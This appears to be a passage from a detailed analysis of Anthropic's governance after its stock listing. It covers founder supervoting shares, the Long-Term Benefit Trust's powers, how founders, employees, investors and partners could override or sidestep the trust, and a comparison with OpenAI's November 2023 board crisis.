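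Class E stock gives employees a vote that does not depend on the size of their financial stake. They can use it on "certain limited matters", which the S-1's cover does not list. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these votes as covering "specified protections", which suggests that employees must agree before Anthropic can remove some rules from its charter.

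Class T stock has no expiry date, but the S-1 includes arrangements for a future without it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Anthropic explains there that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It also considers what would happen if the share passed to someone with no obligation to its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. Those provisions are a weak substitute for the trust, because they let directors put safety ahead of profit but seldom require it.

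### How the Founder LLC votes

The Founder LLC starts with all seven co-founders as members. Popular AI lists them as siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. A majority of the continuing founders decides how to vote the Class F share, which means four people while all seven remain. If only three remained, two would be enough, and those two could be the Amodeis.

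The founders can keep this power after giving up nearly all their stake in the company. New Class A shares do not dilute the 50.1%, and Lichtenberg writes that a founder keeps a say in the vote even after giving away 98% of their shares. A founder's remaining 2% would be 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the offering price. If all seven founders kept only that much, they would cast 50.1% of the general vote while owning about 0.2% of Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares.

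For now, the founders own about 10% of all the stock. Class A makes up at most two-thirds of the stock, so they probably hold around 15% of the Class A votes, or about seven percentage points of the general vote. If the founders all agree, they control roughly 57% of the general vote.

If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the LLC generally has to split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. Suppose that 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal and 40% oppose it. The votes in favour, as percentages of the whole general vote, are:

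Class A: 60% × 49.9 = 29.94

Class F: 60% × 50.1 = 30.06

Total in favour: 60%

The Class F share then has no influence of its own, and the Class A holders decide the outcome. The same proposal would have received only 29.94% of the vote and failed if the founders had instead united against it.

A deadlock can make some proposals easier to pass. Under Delaware's ordinary rule, a charter amendment needs a majority of all votes that could be cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting against it. If only 70% of Class A votes are cast, again splitting 60 to 40, supporters have 42% of all Class A votes, or about 21% of the general vote. If the LLC has to cast all its votes in the same 60 to 40 split, it adds about 30%, and the amendment passes with 51%.

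The founders' own Class A shares would presumably count in that split too, so a founder who lost the argument inside the LLC could still influence the result by voting 240 million shares as an ordinary stockholder.

### Whose consent each change needs

An ordinary charter amendment is the hardest way to weaken the trust. The board must propose the amendment, and the trust elects most of the directors. Stockholders must then approve it, which the founders could do alone unless the charter requires more than a simple majority. If the amendment would harm the Class T share, the trust also gets a separate vote, which Delaware law does not let the charter remove.

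Anthropic's charter could allow an override without the trust's consent by providing in advance that the Class T share loses its powers if the founders and employees vote for this. Delaware law lets a charter make the powers of a class of stock depend on a later event, including a decision by a named group of people. The vote would apply an existing term of the stock instead of amending it, so the trust would have no separate vote.

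The Trust Agreement could provide another way to change the trust, because anyone who can amend it without the trustees may be able to replace them without changing the Class T share. In the September 2026 charter, loops found that converting the share required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. If the present charter kept that rule, the power Mowshowitz describes is probably in the Trust Agreement.

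In 2023, Morley and colleagues described an override by a supermajority of stockholders. If Anthropic had kept a single pooled vote of that kind, the required percentage would determine whether Class A holders mattered. When the founders vote in favour as a group, the support they need from Class A is:

(required percentage − 50.1) ÷ 49.9

The table applies this formula to a simple majority and to the two percentages the charter used for its pooled vote before the listing. It includes the founders' Class A shares in the Class A vote.

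| Share of the general vote required | Class A support needed if the founders unite in favour | Class A support needed if the founders are deadlocked | If the founders unite against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 50% | None | More than 50% | Fails |
| 75% | 49.9% | 75% | Fails |
| 85% | 69.9% | 85% | Fails |

Mowshowitz says the founders need the support of employees, not public investors. This suggests that Anthropic did not simply carry over the old pooled vote, because with a 75% or 85% threshold the founders would also have needed many Class A holders.

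Mowshowitz's conclusion can also be read more narrowly. Zinner confirms that the final prospectus includes the additional approval for one of the trust's four board seats. This approval reportedly lets the nominating committee put the trust's choice or removal of that director to an employee vote. Anthropic is exempt from the usual requirement that the nominating committee be independent, and KSL reports that it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

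The founders and employees could therefore defeat the trust's majority without changing any of its rules. Suppose the director in that seat begins to side with the three directors the founders elected. The trust tries to remove the director, but the committee refuses and the employees support the refusal. The founders' side then has four board votes to the trust's three. When the director's term ends, the trust's choice of a successor needs the same approval.

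If Mowshowitz meant only this, the founders and employees could override the trust but not abolish it. However, the S-1 includes plans for a future without Class T stock, which suggests that somebody can end the arrangement altogether. Stokel-Walker found that changing the structure would be very difficult and require substantial agreement among several parties. This is consistent with founders and employees being able to override the trust together, but the founders probably can't do it alone.

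| Change | Whose consent it needs | What is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appoint a new trustee | A majority of the sitting trustees, after advance notice to the nominating committee | Whether founders and employees can install trustees themselves |
| Fill the restricted Class T seat, or remove its director without alleging misconduct | The trust, and either the nominating committee or the employees | How many employees must agree |
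| Amend the charter to weaken Class T | A majority of the directors, the founders in their general vote, and the trust | Whether employees must also agree, and whether the charter requires larger majorities |
| Convert the Class T share | In September 2026, the trust and supermajorities of several classes | Whether the charter still requires this |
| Amend the Trust Agreement with the trustees' agreement | In 2023, the trustees and the stockholders | Whether the founders' general vote now counts as the stockholders' consent |
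| Override or end the trust against the trustees' wishes | On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and the employees | The required majorities, and whether directors or Class A holders have any say |

Zinner's account of the final prospectus describes the rule on appointing trustees. Under that rule, the committee receives notice of an appointment, and the account does not mention a veto. With four trustees in office, any three can choose the fifth.

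### If the founders and employees agree

Suppose the Class T directors delay a profitable model, and all seven founders and a large majority of employees want to end the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading, they would succeed. Public investors could stop them only if the rules gave Class A holders a separate vote or set a high enough threshold for the pooled vote, and nothing in his conclusion suggests either.

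Before the vote, the trustees' directors could still explain the delay to employees, or replace the chief executive if all four seats were full and the four agreed. But dismissing Dario Amodei would not necessarily remove his say in the override. Lichtenberg describes the rule on the Class F share as depending on who remains in the LLC, so Amodei might stay a member after losing his job, unless the LLC's terms require members to work for Anthropic.

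On Mowshowitz's reading, the override would fail unless both the founders and the employees agreed to it. Either group could therefore stop the other from ending the trust.

### If the founders disagree

Three founders who oppose an override may be unable to prevent it, because the other four are a majority and can direct the whole Class F share. The seven can deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if at least one abstains. A deadlock would become more likely if one founder left, since the remaining six could split three to three.

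The LLC would then ordinarily divide its votes in the same proportion as Class A. If 60% of Class A were in favour, a proposal would have 60% of the general vote, enough for a simple majority but not for a 75% threshold. Outside investors would regain real influence over the trust because the founders could not agree.

However, this depends on whether the deadlock rule applies to an override. Popular AI says that the LLC's votes "generally" follow the Class A proportions, which allows for exceptions. If ending the trust requires the founders' active approval, a deadlock protects the trust. If the ordinary rule applies, the override could still go ahead with the support of Class A holders and employees.

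The difference could affect how founders behave during a dispute. Suppose three founders want to keep the trust, three want to end it, and one is undecided. If a deadlock blocked the override, the undecided founder could abstain and leave the trust in place. Under the ordinary deadlock rule, the same abstention could give the founders' part of the decision to investors, some of whom might see the trust as a burden.

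### If fewer than three founders remain

The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If a fifth founder left, the remaining two could apparently still direct 50.1% of the general vote for up to 90 days. They would have a strong incentive to make any changes they wanted before the share lapsed, although on Mowshowitz's reading they would still need the employees' support to override the trust.

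After the lapse, Class A holders would have the whole general vote and elect the three directors the trust does not choose. The remaining founders would vote only their ordinary shares. Any Class N shares that partners had sold to unaffiliated buyers would also count and could then affect who won.

Outside investors would still need time to replace those three directors. KSL reports that once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years. Investors would elect the general directors of only one group each year. This makes hostile takeovers harder but also makes directors less responsive to stockholders.

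The same change could weaken the trust. When a board has staggered terms, Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors only for cause (misconduct or a similar failing), unless the charter provides otherwise. Without such a provision, the trust could no longer dismiss a Class T director just for refusing to protect a safeguard and would have to wait up to three years for the director's term to end.

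It is less clear who could override the trust at that point. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which suggests that the founders' role in an override would disappear with the Class F share. If so, nobody could override the trustees, and only a court could remove them against their will. Alternatively, the founders' role could pass to Class A holders, who would then need the employees' support. Neither the lapse nor the staggered board determines which of these would happen.

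Mowshowitz's wording also overstates what the trustees could do. According to Popular AI, the S-1 gives them no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees would choose four directors who could outvote the other three, but the executives would still run the company unless those directors intervened.

### How the new rules compare with the old ones

Outside investors have lost power. Before the listing, preferred stockholders elected one director, and two groups of them could each block an override in the group vote. Now investors cannot elect a director by themselves or win a general vote against a united Founder LLC. They had some opportunity to object, because Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve the founders' collective control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

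Investors may have accepted this loss because they expected the founders to make the company more valuable. They could also expect to sell their shares on a public market. Their consent does not show that the change was good for the trust, which is also meant to serve people who own no stock.

The founders have gained power over general matters, and they may also find it easier to override the trust. From November 2025, any two founders could have blocked the old group vote if all seven owned equal amounts of voting stock. Four founders can now direct the Class F share, so two could no longer block an override unless it needs a larger majority than the LLC's ordinary decisions.

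Anthropic had intended overrides to become harder as its technology grew more powerful. An override by investors alone has become much harder, and probably impossible. But an override by insiders may have become easier, because the approval of four founders and a majority of employees would be easier to get than the consent of six founders and two separate groups of investors.

Employees' common stock previously counted in the pooled vote but not in the group vote, so the founders and preferred stockholders could have ended the trust without the employees' agreement. If Mowshowitz is right, that agreement is now necessary.

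The listing has also made it harder to change the trust in secret. US securities rules generally require listed companies to report charter amendments and material changes to stockholders' rights within days. Removing the trust's control of the board would almost certainly require such a report.

### The case for founder control

The best argument for the new rules is that, on a public market, the old ones could have let an activist investor buy enough voting shares, or ally with enough other stockholders, to remove the trustees and appoint directors who cared only about profit. If the share price then rose, the activist could have sold at a gain and left the public with the risk. The founders' 50.1% would prevent this even if they sold most of their own shares.

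The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that, without extra votes, the founders' combined financial stake would have given them only a limited voice once the company had public stockholders. New investors could have outvoted them.

The founders' motives may also differ from those of ordinary investors. Anthropic's S-1 describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The company kept its restrictions on military use during its dispute with the Pentagon. These facts support the view that the present founders will sometimes give up money to protect a safeguard.

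An override can be useful if the trustees fail, because they may serve any number of annual terms and could otherwise stay in office for decades. Founders and employees know more about Anthropic than most stockholders do, so they might recognise a failure sooner.

Extra votes for founders are also common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed such stocks by 2.4 points.

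Ritter's figures are somewhat reassuring for investors, but they are poor evidence about founder control. Founders with the most promising companies may be the ones who can demand extra votes, so their success may not come from the voting structure. Share returns also do not measure whether a company avoids harming other people, which Anthropic's trust is meant to help with.

### The case against founder control

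Critics can answer that the new rules protect the trust from other people but not from Anthropic's founders. When Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The founders, who include the chief executive and the president, make many of the decisions that the trust should check. If the trust's directors tried to replace Dario Amodei, he would have one of the seven votes on whether the founders supported an override, and his sister and five other co-founders would have the rest.

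The founders' independence from investors may make this problem worse. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic prepared the new class of stock to help insulate the founders from outside pressure, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. Investor pressure can push a company to take risks, but it can also restrain executives who waste money or abuse their position. If the founders can ignore investors and override the trust, employees may be the only group left who can stop them.

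The founders' charitable pledges do not remove their financial interest either. At the offering price, a founder who owned 240 million shares and gave away 80% of them would still have stock worth about $4 billion. A higher share price would also increase the value of the founder's donations. A founder who believed those donations would save many lives might have an especially persuasive reason to release a profitable model.

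Employees are an uncertain check on the founders. Many chose Anthropic because of its mission and know enough to judge whether a safety concern is serious. But the executives can hire, promote and dismiss them, and many employees own stock whose value may depend on the next release. At OpenAI, most employees sided with Sam Altman against the board. If Anthropic's staff were equally loyal to Dario Amodei, the trust would lose the vote when it needed their support.

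How Anthropic conducts an employee vote could also affect the result. Staff might hesitate to oppose the founders if executives could see how each person voted. Executives might also have months to campaign while confidentiality rules kept trustees from explaining their concerns. A secret ballot and equal access to information would make the vote a better safeguard.

Popular AI adds that the same small group could shape decisions about safety, access and acceptable use for years. The founders have judged some risks well, but in February 2026 the company they lead replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a narrower commitment. They may sincerely believe that removing another safeguard would serve humanity, and an override would let them act on that belief even if the trustees had good reasons to disagree.

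Under the old rules, the threat of an override gave trustees reason to avoid angering investors and founders at the same time. Now trustees can oppose investors with little fear of an override if the founders support them, but they have more reason to avoid conflict with the founders. They might therefore appoint directors who are firm with investors but cautious about challenging management.

The listing probably made the trust stronger against investors and weaker against the founders. How much weaker depends on what majorities an override requires and whether employees would vote independently. If an override requires nearly all the founders and a large majority of employees, it could be a reasonable remedy when trustees have plainly failed. If four founders and a bare majority of employees are enough, management could use it in an ordinary dispute over a safeguard.

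Anthropic could keep a way to remove bad trustees without letting executives vote on their own overseers. It could bar founders who are executives from taking part in the decision, or require the agreement of Class A holders who do not work for the company. The second option would let investors block an override by insiders but not start one.

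## How investors and partners could weaken the trust without a vote

The trust could stop acting as a check on management without losing any of its legal powers. The trustees could keep the Class T share and the right to replace four directors, but never use them against management because Anthropic might lose money, computing power or staff in a confrontation. The Class T directors could avoid voting against management for the same reason. Holding back might even be the right choice, since Anthropic cannot do safety research if it cannot pay for computers or keep its researchers.

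Fried and Reiter call this the standard criticism of mission guardians. A company can reward people for making a profit, but benefiting society is too open-ended a goal to reward in the same way. Guardians therefore have little to gain from resisting investors, partners, founders and employees who own stock. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, wrote in 2023 that companies like OpenAI need so much cash that even "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive".

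This kind of pressure is hard to trace. A contract can prove that a partner is able to hurt Anthropic, but proving that the trust yielded for that reason would require evidence such as board minutes or a trustee's own account. No such evidence about Anthropic's trust has become public.

### Funding and computing contracts

Much of the pressure comes from payments Anthropic has already agreed to make. Zinner puts its commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 30, 2026. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic must make these payments even if its directors delay the model whose sales were meant to cover them.

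Several companies that sell Anthropic computing power also finance the company. Rijo examined the contracts Anthropic filed with its S-1 and found that some of this financing depends on Anthropic's revenue or on how many chips arrive.

Google's agreement creates the clearest link between a safety decision and money. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so if the Class T directors delayed a model and sales fell short, Google might not have to pay. Because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract, outsiders cannot tell whether a one-month delay would matter or only a much longer one.

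The listing weakened Google's leverage over Anthropic. Zinner reports that just before the listing, Anthropic could still draw $20 billion under the agreement if it met the conditions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that Google also had an option to buy $10 billion of non-voting stock at the offering price. When Google bought the stock, the amount Anthropic could still draw fell to $10 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing after costs, so it could now manage without the remaining $10 billion.

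Amazon gets more influence from its other business with Anthropic than from its shares. Rijo reports that Amazon caps its stake at 12%, but Zinner puts its holding after the offering at 14.6%. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) adds that Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted all its remaining notes into stock. Both figures exceed 12%, so the cap may apply only to certain shares, or the two companies may have changed or waived it.

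The cap, whatever it covers, does not reduce Anthropic's dependence on Amazon as a supplier. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Cloud marketplaces, where large technology companies resell Claude, also brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

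Amazon also depends on Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that Amazon's convertible notes give it a claim to 1.84 billion shares, worth $152.8 billion at the offering price. Each $1 drop in the share price would reduce the value of that claim by $1.84 billion. A threat by Amazon to cut Anthropic off is less believable because Amazon would hurt itself by doing so, but its stake also gives it a strong reason to object to a costly delay.

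Broadcom's financing works differently. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, as rent for chips. Anthropic never receives the money in cash. A note normally carries 9% annual interest, but the rate is 13% if Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a Breach Period. The interest joins the debt every quarter, so the first year's interest on $10 billion of notes would be:

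At 9%: $10 billion × (1.0225⁴ − 1) = $0.93 billion

At 13%: $10 billion × (1.0325⁴ − 1) = $1.36 billion

A breach would therefore add about $430 million a year for every $10 billion of new notes. Delaying a model would presumably not be a breach in itself, but directors would have to consider whether the lost sales might cause one.

An investor appears to have used funding to change the structure of another AI company. OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made new funding conditional on removing the cap, and that this was apparently one reason for OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's first plan would also have ended its nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that part after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Anthropic's trust has no public official to intervene on its behalf.

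Nobody has documented a similar demand at Anthropic. Zinner stresses that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

### The share price and the need for new capital

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) also reports that critics think public ownership will test that commitment. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

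A falling share price would not reduce the money Anthropic has already raised. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, and the proceeds of the listing bring the total to roughly $248 billion, about three and a half times the bills due in the first year. If executives argued in early 2027 that the company could not afford to hold a model back for three months, the trustees would have good grounds to disagree.

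The pressure will grow as the money runs down. Future sales or new capital must cover the other $650 billion or so of commitments, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing power than it has ordered. At the offering price of $83, Anthropic could raise $50 billion by selling about 600 million new shares. If the price had fallen by 30%, it would have to sell about 860 million. The extra shares would equal about 1.5% of the roughly 17 billion in existence, a real but modest cost to existing owners.

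Lenders may react more sharply than stockholders. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the companies building data centres for Anthropic watch its credit rating, not its share price. A long delay that hurt revenue could make those projects more expensive to finance even if stockholders stayed calm.

Demand for Anthropic's stock was strong, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested before the listing that some investors might pay less for it because the company is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic had proposed a range of $70 to $78 but sold the shares at $83, and they closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading. Investors may have accepted that the trust could cost them money or assumed that it never would.

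The cover of Anthropic's S-1 describes the directors' duty to balance different interests without putting profit first, and refers buyers to risk factors about the governance structure. Mowshowitz discusses one part of the filing under the heading "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", but he thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

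These disclosures give directors some protection, because investors who bought after reading them will find it harder to claim that Anthropic misled them. But the disclosures do not commit directors to any particular sacrifice. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes similar promises to benefit humanity from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a promise general enough for three competitors to make will seldom settle whether to release a model.

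According to Fried and Reiter, Tallarita's earlier research with Lucian Bebchuk stresses two of the incentives that Anthropic named in 2023: appointment by investors and pay linked to the share price. The trust removes the first for four of Anthropic's seven directors. It may not remove the second, because Anthropic describes only the trustees as financially disinterested, and the directors they elect may own stock. The trust also does not remove the company's need for cash, which was Tallarita's concern about OpenAI.

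Tallarita returned to the subject shortly before the listing, discussing with Kevin Frazier what would make safety commitments last when they conflict sharply with profit (*Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026)). Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a test of whether the people with authority to pause a release still use it after the company misses a revenue target. Anthropic has not yet faced that test as a listed company.

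### Employees whose wealth is in stock

Employees can pressure a board in a way investors cannot, because they can leave and take their knowledge with them. Fried and Reiter cite a description of employees with equity as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the company's social mission. An engineer with $5 million of Anthropic stock would lose $500,000 if a delay cut the share price by 10%.

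The listing has changed these incentives in both directions. Employees can now see the value of their stock every day, so the cost of a delay is more obvious. Once they are free to sell, however, they can move their savings elsewhere and depend less on the next release. An employee who has sold several million dollars of stock can also afford to resign in protest, whether over a delay or the removal of a safeguard.

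Anthropic's contracts only lightly penalise employees who leave for a competitor. Rijo found that these employees lose their Class E stock, which gives them a say in Anthropic's future but has no financial value. If Mowshowitz is right that employees can join the founders in overruling the trust, staff who want to defeat the trustees would do better to stay and vote.

Many people joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they could press the trustees to be stricter. There is no public record of staff pressing the trust in either direction.

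### Lawsuits over the balancing duty

Stockholders can also sue the directors over their balancing duty. Since the listing, the threshold for suing has been $2 million in stock, including nonvoting stock, so Amazon and Google could sue even though their shares normally carry no votes.

These suits are derivative, meaning stockholders sue on the company's behalf. Any damages would go to Anthropic, and Delaware lets companies protect directors from paying damages for honest misjudgments. If the plaintiff wins, the court might block a decision or order the board to reconsider it. But as the ruling of July 2026 confirmed, a court will usually defer to directors who were informed and had no personal conflict. Under Delaware law, merely owning the company's stock is not such a conflict.

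An investor who sued over a delayed model would therefore probably lose if the board had kept a good record of its reasons. The investor would have a stronger case against an ordinary company. The investment firm Variant notes in *AI Governance* that a Delaware court in 2010 did not let the directors of a for-profit company protect its "culture" at stockholders' expense. Public benefit corporations are an exception to that rule.

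The same leniency protects directors who give in to commercial pressure. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued in 2024 to hold the company to its mission. According to Variant, the court dismissed the suit in 2026 because Musk had filed it too late, and did not rule on whether the mission was binding.

A safety charity could now buy $2 million of Anthropic stock and sue the directors for neglecting the mission. It would find it just as hard to win, but if the case survived long enough, the court could order Anthropic to hand over internal documents. These might show whether directors had dropped a safeguard because of a partner's threat. Directors of either persuasion may worry more about having to testify about their reasons than about losing.

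### OpenAI in November 2023

The events at OpenAI are the best-known test of whether a board can use its legal powers against this kind of pressure. OpenAI's commercial business was then a subsidiary of a nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors had complete control of the business and chose their own successors. They apparently owned little or no stock and had no duty to make money for investors. OpenAI had warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft owned 49% of the business and had committed up to $13 billion to it.

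The nonprofit's board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. Fried and Reiter reconstruct what happened from press reports:

- **November 17.** Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and director in a video call at noon. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had learned of the decision only moments before, publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI.
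- **The following two days.** Microsoft pressed in private for Altman's return, and Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for it. OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission".
- **November 19.** The directors refused to back down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.
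- **November 20.** About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying that they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
- **November 22.** The board agreed to reinstate Altman. Every director except D'Angelo left, two new directors joined, and Microsoft later gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

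The directors gave way because they would otherwise have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff, though nobody had outvoted them or challenged their authority in court. The employees' threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and hiring them would have let Microsoft rebuild OpenAI's work elsewhere. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Murati and Sutskever, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, eventually left to start competing companies.

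It is less certain that the board was defending a safeguard. Press reports described worries that Altman was selling products too quickly and not keeping directors informed. The board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But Stokel-Walker notes that the later independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, and Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may simply not have liked Altman. The reversal is strong evidence that employees and partners can defeat a board, but weaker evidence about how they would respond to a clearly explained safety decision.

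### Which of those conditions hold at Anthropic

| Condition | OpenAI in November 2023 | Anthropic since the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest partners' stakes | Microsoft, 49% | Amazon, 14.6%; Google, 13.4% |
| Partners' power to elect directors | None | None through their non-voting stock |
| Equity held by the guardians | Apparently little or none | None for trustees; directors may own some |
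| Who could replace the directors | The directors themselves | The trust for four seats, the founders for three |
| Chief executive's votes | One of six on the board | One of seven on the board, plus a say in the founders' 50.1% |
| Employees' alternative | Jobs at Microsoft | No known standing offer |

Issuing non-voting stock to partners gives the trust only limited protection. Microsoft could not elect OpenAI's directors, but it had influence through its money and its ability to hire OpenAI's staff. Anthropic is in a better position than OpenAI was, mainly because it has several large partners and far more cash. If one supplier threatened to withdraw, Anthropic might find replacements, though replacing one this large could take a long time.

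The founders' voting control would make Dario Amodei harder to remove than Altman, who lost his board seat along with his job. Amodei would keep his board seat if the founders supported him, and Rijo reports that Amodei also holds irrevocable proxies to vote the shares of two charities. Employees might side with a chief executive even more quickly if the founders still backed him.

OpenAI's directors also show the limits of choosing overseers who own no equity. A trustee without stock will not lose money when the price falls, but may still care deeply whether Anthropic survives. A trustee who believes the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading AI companies has a reason to give in when employees threaten to leave.

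The trustees could choose a smaller confrontation than OpenAI's directors did when they dismissed a popular chief executive without warning and with very little explanation. If the trustees asked to delay a model for six weeks, published their reasons and had support from outside reviewers, employees would have less cause to revolt, and partners would lose much less than if the company collapsed.

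The trust is not publicly known to have pushed for anything its partners or investors opposed. It might have done so over the February 2026 change to the scaling policy, since the old promise to pause could have become very expensive, but the trustees' advice is not public. The trustees were slow to fill board seats, perhaps to avoid conflict or perhaps just because suitable people were hard to recruit.

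Competition would add to the pressure in any future dispute. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies are unlikely to do society much good, because rivals without guardians will rush to take the opportunities they turn down. The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have board safety committees. If such a rule also covered Anthropic's established competitors, directors who held back a model would at least know that rival boards had to consider the same danger.

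## Whether a sale or merger could escape the trust

A buyer might escape the trust's rules without changing them by moving Anthropic's business somewhere they do not apply. It could acquire the company, its assets or just a copy of a model. The trustees have no general veto over such deals. Their main defence is that most such deals need the board's approval, and the trust elects four of the seven directors.

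These are Delaware's ordinary rules, to which a charter can add further requirements:

| Route | Board approval | Stockholder approval | Separate Class T vote | The trust afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase of Class A shares | None | None, since each holder decides whether to sell | No | Keeps its share and its four seats |
| Merger | Majority | Majority of the general vote | Only if the charter extends one to mergers | May lose its share |
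| Sale of substantially all assets | Majority | Majority of the general vote | No | Keeps its share in a company without the business |
| Move to another state | Majority | Majority of the general vote | Only if the charter provides one | Depends on the new charter |
| Transfer or licence of a model | Depends on the company's own rules | None, unless the deal covers substantially all assets | No | Keeps its powers at Anthropic but has none over the recipient |

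Wherever stockholders must approve, the founders can do so alone with their 50.1%.

### Buying voting shares

A buyer who acquired every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the Class T seats. Buying out Amazon and Google as well would not raise that percentage.

The founders could help the buyer if enough of them left the Founder LLC for the Class F share to lapse. The buyer would then control the whole general vote and could elect three directors, but the trust would still elect four. At the offering price, the buyer would have spent well over a trillion dollars without gaining control of the board.

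Under Delaware law, anyone who acquires 15% of a listed company's voting stock without the board's prior approval must generally wait three years before merging with the company, unless it has opted out of the rule. The Class T directors could refuse that approval.

Buying the Class T share looks harder still. loops found that the September 2026 charter exempted the trust's entry into the Voting Agreement from counting as a "Transfer" of its stock. The charter probably restricts transfers, since Anthropic would hardly have needed the exemption otherwise. The trustees would also breach their duties if they sold the share for private gain.

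### Merging Anthropic into another company

In a typical acquisition, the buyer sets up a subsidiary and merges it into the target company. The target survives under the buyer's ownership, and the merger agreement can replace its charter. A new charter for Anthropic could leave out Class T stock, and the agreement could cancel the trust's share without payment because the share has no economic rights.

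The board must approve the agreement before stockholders vote on it. Amazon and Google have large financial stakes but would ordinarily have no vote on it, and the founders could outvote every public investor.

It is less clear whether the trust would have a vote. Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote on charter amendments that would harm it, but the state's courts treat a merger as a different procedure with its own rules. A class can veto a harmful merger only if the charter gives it that right. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court enforced such a clause against Avatex, which planned to eliminate its preferred stock by merging into its own subsidiary. The charter gave the preferred stockholders a vote on harmful changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise", and the court held that those words covered the plan.

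The charters of venture-backed companies often include similar wording, so Anthropic's may well include it too. If it does, the trustees can block a merger that would cancel their share, even if all seven directors support it. Otherwise, they have to rely on the directors to reject it.

Without that clause, a merger could also avoid the 75% board vote that the earlier charter required for changes to its section on Class T stock. That vote took six of the seven directors, but an ordinary merger needs only four, so the founders' three directors and one Class T director could help end the trust through a merger.

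### Selling the business without the company

Anthropic could instead sell its models, contracts and research and remain a separate company. If these were substantially all of its assets, both the board and the stockholders would have to approve the sale. Delaware sets no fixed percentage for "substantially all". Its courts consider how vital the assets are and whether selling them would fundamentally change the business. Anthropic might therefore be able to sell one product line with only the board's approval.

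The trust would get no separate vote on an asset sale, because such a sale does not alter the charter. It would keep its share and could still elect a majority of the company's board, but the company would own mostly cash. The buyer would own the models and would not be subject to the trust.

The founders might not like this route because the cash from the sale would stay with the company. At the offering price, Anthropic's shares are worth about $1.4 trillion in total. If it sold for that much, the Class T directors would have a large say in whether the company paid the money to stockholders or spent some of it on its mission, for example on safety research. Founders and investors would probably want a firm promise of a payout before they agreed to sell.

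### Moving to another state

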